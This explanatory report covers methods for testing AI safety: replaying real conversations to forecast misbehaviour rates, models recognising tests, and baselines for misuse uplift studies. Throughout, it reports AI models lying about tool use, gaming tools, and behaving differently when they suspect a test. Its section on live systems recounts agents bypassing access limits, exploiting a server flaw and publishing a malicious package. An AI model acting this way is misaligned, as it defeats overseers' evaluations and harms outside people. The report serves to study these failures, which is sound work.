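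This repeatability helps with debugging, because a developer can fix a fault and run the same scenario again. But simulated users expose some faults better than others. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of those with people. Most of the failures with people began with the customer, for example through a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. A developer who tested only with simulated customers might therefore never learn that the agent handles confused customers badly.

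Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. In *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), AI models explain care instructions to simulated patients leaving hospital. The paper similarly presents this test as a screening step before tests with people, not as evidence that a model is ready for real patients. The best of the eight models covered only about 70% of the required topics. Its developer can start fixing the gaps without knowing how realistic the simulated patients were, but would need real patients to find out how much people understand and remember.

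## Can replayed conversations predict how a new model behaves after release?

A developer with millions of recorded conversations can give real users' messages to a new model and see how it replies, instead of having a language model imitate users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Real users' messages don't have the excessive politeness and patience of simulated users. But the recorded messages come from an earlier period, and people may write differently to the new model.

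### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message, including the old model's earlier replies, and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
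4. The researchers fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model grades the replies. The share that it flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone asked the old model to draft a cover letter and then to look up the employer's latest results. The new model would receive the first request, the old model's draft and the second request. If it invented the results and claimed to have looked them up, the grader would flag the reply as "lying about tools".

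The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hateful text or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty or poor work. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and apps that other companies had built on the models, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses.

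### What the researchers fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first is that every rate will stay the same as the last model's, which makes the last model's conversations a historical control. The second is based on OpenAI's existing test, a set of hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The test covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. To turn its results into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind through the results of only three earlier models.

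On 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts, the statistical tests and the two-week period in which they would measure the real rates. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the following day. The researchers therefore made the main forecasts without knowing the real rates, but not entirely before the release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

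Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. A programming error had made the hard prompts look less accurate than they were. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a worse forecast. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The table gives the p-values at each stage, where a low value is evidence that the simulation forecast better than its rival:

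| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against the previous rate | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts registered before release did not clearly beat either alternative. After corrections, the comparison with hard prompts had a p-value just below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

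### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which problems will become more common. Three releases and the nine kinds of content that the hard prompts cover gave 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of these the real rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so for 7 (54%). When Williams and colleagues included the kinds of misbehaviour that the hard prompts don't cover, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

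Extremism accounts for part of the gap between 92% and 54%. No model had failed any of the hard prompts in that category, so they could not predict any change there, which led to three of their six errors. The simulation had no advantage on the 14 smaller changes, where it was right about 8 and the hard prompts about 9. Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was right about all four and the hard prompts about two, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to settle the matter.

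Each forecast of direction compares two simulated rates, so errors common to both cancel out. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulation underestimated both real rates but got the direction right. Among the large changes, it got the direction wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

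### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated and real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, giving 60 forecasts. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 100 to 200. The median error was 1.5-fold, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

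Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so any forecast that gets this pattern right will correlate well with the real rates. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies but gave unsafe help with self-harm in only about 4. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both.

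The registered test was similarly close. The simulation did better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The researchers scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score per reply is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

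and a lower score is better. Under this rule, a twofold error costs about ten times as much in a category that is ten times as common, so a few common problems largely determine the average. The table shows some of the simulation's clearest successes and failures, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulated rate for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
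| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's success in predicting lies about tools almost exactly offset its failure in predicting fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulated rate was 21 times too low and would have led a developer to expect the problem to shrink, when it actually tripled.

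### When is the previous rate a better forecast?

A forecast of no change is wrong by as much as the real rate changes. The simulation can predict a change, but its predictions are typically off by about 1.5-fold. It should therefore be more accurate than the no-change forecast when the real rate changes by more than that, and less accurate when the rate changes little. The results fit this pattern. Of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer in 8. Of the other 9, it was closer in only 3, and by small margins.

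Williams and colleagues argue that the larger changes matter most, which is reasonable, since a developer mainly wants a warning when something gets much worse. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Choosing the categories afterwards also biases the comparison against using the previous rate as the prediction, because its error in every chosen category is at least 1.5-fold by definition.

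Developers can judge the simulation more fairly by how it did when it forecast a large change. For GPT-5.4, eight of its forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold. In four of these categories, the forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was. In the other four, including fabricated facts and calculator hacking, it was further away. With only eight cases, the true success rate could be much higher or lower, but forecasts of large changes were not reliable enough to accept without further testing.

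The simulation did better when compared with the hard prompts, predicting the rate more accurately in six of nine categories. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt that asked for help with non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 flagged replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

### Where the errors came from

The forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Any difference between that replay and the real rate must come from the environment or chance, because the model and the conversations are the same:

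forecast / real rate = (replay on own conversations / real rate) × (forecast / replay on own conversations).

Suppose GPT-5.4's real rate is 20 per 100,000. Replaying it on its own conversations gives 10, and replaying it on GPT-5.2's conversations gives 15. The environment then halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the real rate. The two errors partly cancel, which leaves the forecast 25% too low, while either error alone would put it off by 50%.

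In the study, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold, so the environment must have caused at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the models through different software from what serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is fairly good news for the method, since a developer can repair its own software more easily than predict what people will ask next month.

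Before a release, a developer can partly check the environment by comparing the old model's simulated rate with its real one. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. However, applying this correction to all nine kinds of disallowed content improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The environment's error may differ between models, or the rates of the rarer kinds may be too noisy for the correction to work.

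Changes in the conversations are harder to correct because misbehaviour rates vary even while the same model is in use. The median week-to-week variation within a single deployment was larger than the median change between models, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods, more than three months for GPT-5, but now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice, though a short window could miss seasonal uses such as exam revision.

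### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of a million older conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users volunteered to let researchers publish their conversations anonymously in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

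The team replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations to each of three models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who relied on them would still choose the wrong model more than a third of the time.

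*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. It found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replay reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the models in the original conversations could not have done it. Errors were about 37 times as large for problems connected with tools and long tasks as for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so the sample contains little of the work people now give to AI agents.

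Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's graders use this reasoning to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar problems rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the main study, a difference that chance could explain. The error grew more for some judgments, and Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

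Unlike private data, WildChat lets anyone test models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers and used an OpenAI model to judge the replies. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI judge barely changed the ranking, but this can't rule out a bias that both judges share.

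### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times during one task. The files have usually changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to the live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. If the agent asks for the contents of a file, this tool simulator writes what the computer would probably have returned. To test it, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4. The simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to data on the network.

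To measure realism, they gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This doesn't show that the simulated tasks produce the right rate of misbehaviour. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in 1,000 tasks, the simulator could fail in every such case and still get a score near 50%. The judge and the simulator were also versions of the same model, so they may have overlooked the same faults. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks was a more direct check, and it produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. Even so, the original conversation helps less when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, which is more likely when the new model is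 more capable.

### Longer conversations, rare harms and new features

Each replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. The new model also continues a conversation that the old model partly wrote. Suppose the new model is more likely than the old one to encourage a user's delusions. Ten of its replies might leave the user in a much worse state, but in the replay the old model wrote the first nine. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Simulating more turns may be unnecessary for forecasting common faults in single replies, but their graders looked only at the final reply and would probably miss harm that builds up gradually.

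Replayed conversations can also miss rare harms. OpenAI estimates that its simulations can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Replaying more of the risky conversations and reweighting the results would help only if researchers know roughly which conversations are risky and the old conversations contain situations that could trigger the failure.

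A new feature may create situations that no old conversation contains. When a chatbot first gains access to people's email, for example, its developer has no records of anyone asking it to send messages. All the models in the study belonged to the same series and did similar things, so its results provide little evidence about a release that changes what people can do with the product.

There is also little evidence that the automated audit can discover new problems. The only example is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before the release, but the researchers ran this test afterwards. When they audited real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit never misses a problem that appears at least ten times, they could rule out any new kind more common than about one reply in 35,000.

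Every rate in the study also depends on the grader. If the grader misses half of the harmful replies both before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. Comparing forecasts with later measurements can't reveal this error, because both use the same grader. The problem could grow if future models show less of their intentions in the chain of thought.

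### Later forecasts and who checks them

OpenAI has since used the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the method as "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares a simulation of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 so that shared errors cancel. The comparison predicted that the new model would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%) and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task.

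When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for dishonesty and similar problems. A 1.5-fold error is larger than the predicted 30% fall in false claims, so that forecast is useful only if the simulation is wrong by about the same factor for both models. OpenAI also tested many categories at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance.

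By July, OpenAI should have been able to compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after that release. It said it couldn't do so fairly because it had changed the simulation too much, and it promised to make such checks a priority. Improving the method had made it harder to test. A developer could do both by keeping a copy of the old graders and software and running them on a sample of the new model's conversations.

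The best later evidence comes from OpenAI employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that the model, when working as a coding agent, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored employees' use, it found an increase of similar size. But some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's conversations alone.

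In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a similar simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. Accounting only for sampling error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The simulated tools were also easier to recognise than in the original study. A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about its own employees' use, not the public's.

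In all these cases, OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the graders and held the data. Registering the forecasts publicly made it harder to change them unnoticed, and Williams and colleagues reported corrections that weakened their own results. Outsiders can recalculate the scores from the published rates, but they can't check those rates without access to the conversations.

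## What happens when the model can tell a test from real use?

Clinical trials avoid telling patients which treatment they are getting where they can, because people who know behave differently. Patients who know they are taking the new drug may report less pain, and those who know they aren't may look for treatment elsewhere. Being observed can also change behaviour. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers in the 1920s and 1930s believed that workers produced more because they were being studied.

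A clinical trial can still give a useful comparison when patients know they are being watched. If researchers watch both groups equally closely, much of the effect cancels out, and knowing about a trial has little influence on whether a patient dies. In a safety test, however, the outcome is the model's behaviour. A model may recognise a test from a simulated user's odd phrasing or an implausible company network, and then behave better or worse than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

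As with other errors in a simulation, running more tests doesn't help. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, s its rate of harmful answers in those tests, and u its rate when it doesn't suspect a test. The evaluator measures

a × s + (1 − a) × u.

If u is 6%, s is 2% and the model recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 2.8%, less than half the rate in real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that test results alone can't distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only when it detects some feature of tests, even if that feature identifies tests imperfectly. Test results alone also can't show whether the model adjusts its behaviour strategically or has merely learned habits that depend on test-like wording.

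### Three ways to measure awareness

A model that could recognise a test if asked may not be thinking about it while it works, so Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model each finished transcript and asked whether the transcript came from real use or a test. An automated monitor searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader might check. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls awareness "prompted" when the model shows it in answer to a direct question and "unprompted" when the model mentions it spontaneously.

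| Transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test unprompted | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
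| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

GPT-5.2 identified nearly every traditional test but classified only about one in twenty real or replayed conversations as a test. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Replaying a conversation therefore seems to add few cues that it is a test. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. A new model might notice that it wouldn't have written the earlier replies in an old conversation.

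The measures can give very different results for the same test. GPT-5.2 could identify almost all the AIME transcripts as tests, yet it rarely reasoned about oversight while solving the problems. The zeros for unprompted remarks don't show that it was unaware, because the monitor for them counted only mentions of alignment tests. The direct question may overstate what the model noticed at the time, since the copy that answers can read the whole transcript.

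GPT-5.2's explanations suggest that it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied the format and context of prompts separately and found that openly available models also depend on such cues. It measured detection as the probability that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the varied prompts, the best model scored only 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.491, down from 0.644 on ordinary chat data. Evaluators can remove some cues by changing the format, but a more capable model may still suspect a test because of the situation the prompt describes.

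### Does awareness change what models do?

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* tested this by "steering", which means strengthening or weakening particular patterns of activity inside a model. The researchers located patterns linked to test awareness and altered them while the models handled requests for harmful actions. The table shows how often three models carried out such requests in realistic scenarios:

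| Model | No steering | Steered towards awareness | Steered away from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Steering Qwen3 away from awareness doubled its harmful actions, so an ordinary test would probably understate its risk. The other two models did more harm when they were more aware, perhaps because they treated the request as an exercise with no real victims. Ordinary tests could therefore overstate their risk. Without steering, QwQ carried out 69.7% of the requests in openly hypothetical scenarios, almost twice its rate in realistic ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that a hypothetical framing turned refusals into compliance about twice as often as it turned compliance into refusals.

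Some of these differences may depend on the purpose a model attributes to the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B answered a set of safety questions and complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning described a test of its boundaries. Sycophancy may also contribute, as when trial participants guess what researchers hope to find and try to please them. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), strengthening patterns linked to sycophancy raised one model's evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening patterns linked to scheming did.

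According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a 2025 steering experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, so awareness had probably been improving its test results. But a model that is worse at spotting suspicious content may also misbehave because it misjudges suspicious requests.

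Awareness can also inflate scores on tests of ability. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Its score on those questions reflects skill at finding an answer key, which is of little use to someone with an ordinary question.

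Other experiments have found hardly any effect. In one, researchers took eight openly available models and, a third of the way through their reasoning, inserted either a remark about being in a test or an unrelated remark. The answers barely differed between the two on questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas or politics. When models brought up being in a test on their own, the pooled results shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points.

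A remark inserted at the beginning had more influence, moving political answers 11.3 points towards taking no position, so the models may settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. The averages also hid some large differences between models. GPT-OSS-120b's political answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models became more noncommittal. The models also gave few unsafe answers to begin with, so awareness of the test could not make them look much safer.

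A study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK's AISI, which Bharadwaj discusses on the Alignment Forum, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that spoken awareness of being tested inflates measured safety, but its causal evidence came from one model, Kimi K2.5, on one benchmark. The two results are compatible if some models react to tests and many don't.

Experiments that add or delete remarks also can't rule out a reaction the model doesn't mention. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to Python code more often in tests than in deployment. They then regenerated the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap between test and deployment was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. These figures don't show how common such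 reactions are in other models, because the researchers trained this one in. They do show that a chain of thought with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model behaved as it would in deployment.

### When awareness spoils a comparison

An evaluator comparing two models has two simulated arms, so errors due to awareness cancel only if they are equal. In the formula above, each model's error is a × (s − u), which depends both on how often it recognises tests and on how it reacts. The following invented examples assume that the models rarely mistake real use for a test. Except for the old model in the last row, they give harmful answers in 2% of the tests they recognise:

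| Case | Tests recognised, old and new | True harmful rates, old and new | Measured rates, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awareness, equally safe | 50%, 50% | 6%, 6% | 4%, 4% |
| New model more aware, equally safe | 20%, 80% | 6%, 6% | 5.2%, 2.8% |
| New model more aware, less safe | 20%, 80% | 6%, 8% | 5.2%, 3.2% |
| Equal awareness, but the old model is harmful in 10% of recognised tests | 50%, 50% | 6%, 6% | 8%, 4% |

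When only the new model gets better at recognising tests, it appears to give 46% fewer harmful answers without being any safer. It can even look safer than the old model when it is more dangerous. Equal awareness protects the comparison only if the models also react alike when they recognise a test, and the steering results for Qwen3 and QwQ suggest that even related models may react differently. If both models in the third row had recognised 50% of tests, the measured rates would have been 5% for the less safe new model and 4% for the old one. The ranking would be right, but the difference would be half its true size.

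Awareness can differ even between very similar models. Bharadwaj points to OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which share a base model and training data and differ only in the length of the last training stage. Newer open models tend to mention tests more often, so an apparent safety gain over an older model may partly be a gain in awareness. But Williams and colleagues found that such remarks fell in real traffic, from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4.

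Discarding every transcript that mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. The scenarios a model recognises may be the ones with the most blatant temptations, so discarding them could introduce selection bias by leaving the two models with different scenarios. It would also keep transcripts in which a model noticed the test but didn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often. It is better to give both models material with few cues that it is a test, such as replayed conversations, and to report each model's awareness of being tested alongside its results.

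### Realism and live systems

For agents, live websites and other real systems provide the most realistic test, but they also expose outsiders to the agent's mistakes.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

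Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The UK's AISI had already encountered a more serious problem with live internet access. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

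Cutting off an agent's internet access protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic. Evaluators can instead give the agent saved copies of websites, or let it read live pages but not change anything. Neither fully reproduces what happens when an agent submits a form, and an agent waiting for a confirmation email that never arrives has a new reason to suspect a test. Evaluators could also tell the agent to treat the situation as real, but the wording may matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a particular marker in tests. Telling the model it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model.

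A model with live access may still not treat its surroundings as real. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed incidents in which Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When the researchers reran parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the situation was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

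Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems. The lower rate could mean that the newer models are less reckless, or that they are less likely to conclude that an environment is simulated.

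## What should AI help be compared with in studies of misuse?

Studies of misuse usually involve real people, which avoids the problems of simulated users. But researchers still have to decide what an attacker would have used without the AI, and that alternative can be hard to recreate. In an uplift study, some participants can use AI and others can't, and researchers compare how well the two groups do the same task. For safety, participants work on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task or write a plan that nobody carries out.

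Measured uplift depends as much on what the control group may use as on the AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Some had limited their control groups to basic internet search, while others had provided other software or access to human experts. In their safety policies, developers promise stronger safeguards once an AI reaches certain capability thresholds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many of these thresholds don't specify whether the people in the baseline have AI.

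### Three possible baselines

Suppose that 25% of novices can complete a task with a new model. The table uses invented success rates to show how much the estimated uplift could vary with the baseline:

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2023 | 8% | 17 points | How much has the risk grown since 2023? |
| Today's internet without chatbots | 10% | 15 points | How much do chatbots add today? |
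| Today's internet with freely available models | 22% | 3 points | How much would releasing this model add? |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the 2023 baseline to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards against helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It compared what people with a basic scientific background could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources", assuming they had funding and up to a year. The comparison was meant to show how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

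That makes the 2023 baseline useful to a government deciding whether society needs new defences. It usually gives the highest estimate because it counts everything that has improved since then, including things that may have nothing to do with AI, such as better instructional videos. But the estimate could be too low if websites have since removed dangerous material, because people in 2023 would then have done better than people using today's web.

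Anthropic acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Results from a 2023 study would be a historical control and therefore subject to drift. Researchers could instead recruit a new control group and block its access to AI, but those people may have spent years learning from chatbots, and they would still find web pages written since 2023. The date is also ambiguous because ChatGPT was available throughout 2023, so researchers have to say whether "2023 tools" include it. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy with a complete rewrite in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

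Comparing AI users with people who have today's internet but no chatbots avoids most of the drift, because both groups use the same web in the same weeks. The result can help a developer decide whether chatbots should refuse a certain kind of request. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, since an attacker who can't use one chatbot can try another.

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, the most relevant baseline includes the models that anyone can already download. Nobody can recall those models, so an attacker would still have them if the developer kept the new one private. This baseline usually gives the lowest estimate of how much the new model would help an attacker, and the estimate falls further as downloadable models improve.

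Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for similar reasoning. The company said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little further risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

This reasoning is risky because many small increases can add up. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the web alone, and developers accept any release that adds less than 5 points. The first model raises the success rate to 13%. Free models soon catch up, so the next release is compared with a baseline of 13% and raises the rate to 16%. After five such releases, 25% of novices can complete the task, although each release added only 3 points.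 A developer could avoid this by reporting uplift against both free models and a fixed earlier baseline.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

In a drug trial, patients in the control group usually can't get the new drug. In an uplift study, they may have a chatbot on their phone. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, then

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift.

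If 30% of participants succeed with AI and 10% succeed without it, the true uplift is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group cheats by using AI, that group's success rate rises to 15% and the measured uplift falls to 15 points, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Researchers who know c can divide the measured uplift by 1 − c, which gives 20 points again. But people may not admit to cheating, and those who cheat may gain more or less from AI than others. Excluding the cheaters can introduce selection bias. If most of them turned to AI because they were stuck, the remaining control group will be unusually capable, and the study will still underestimate the uplift.

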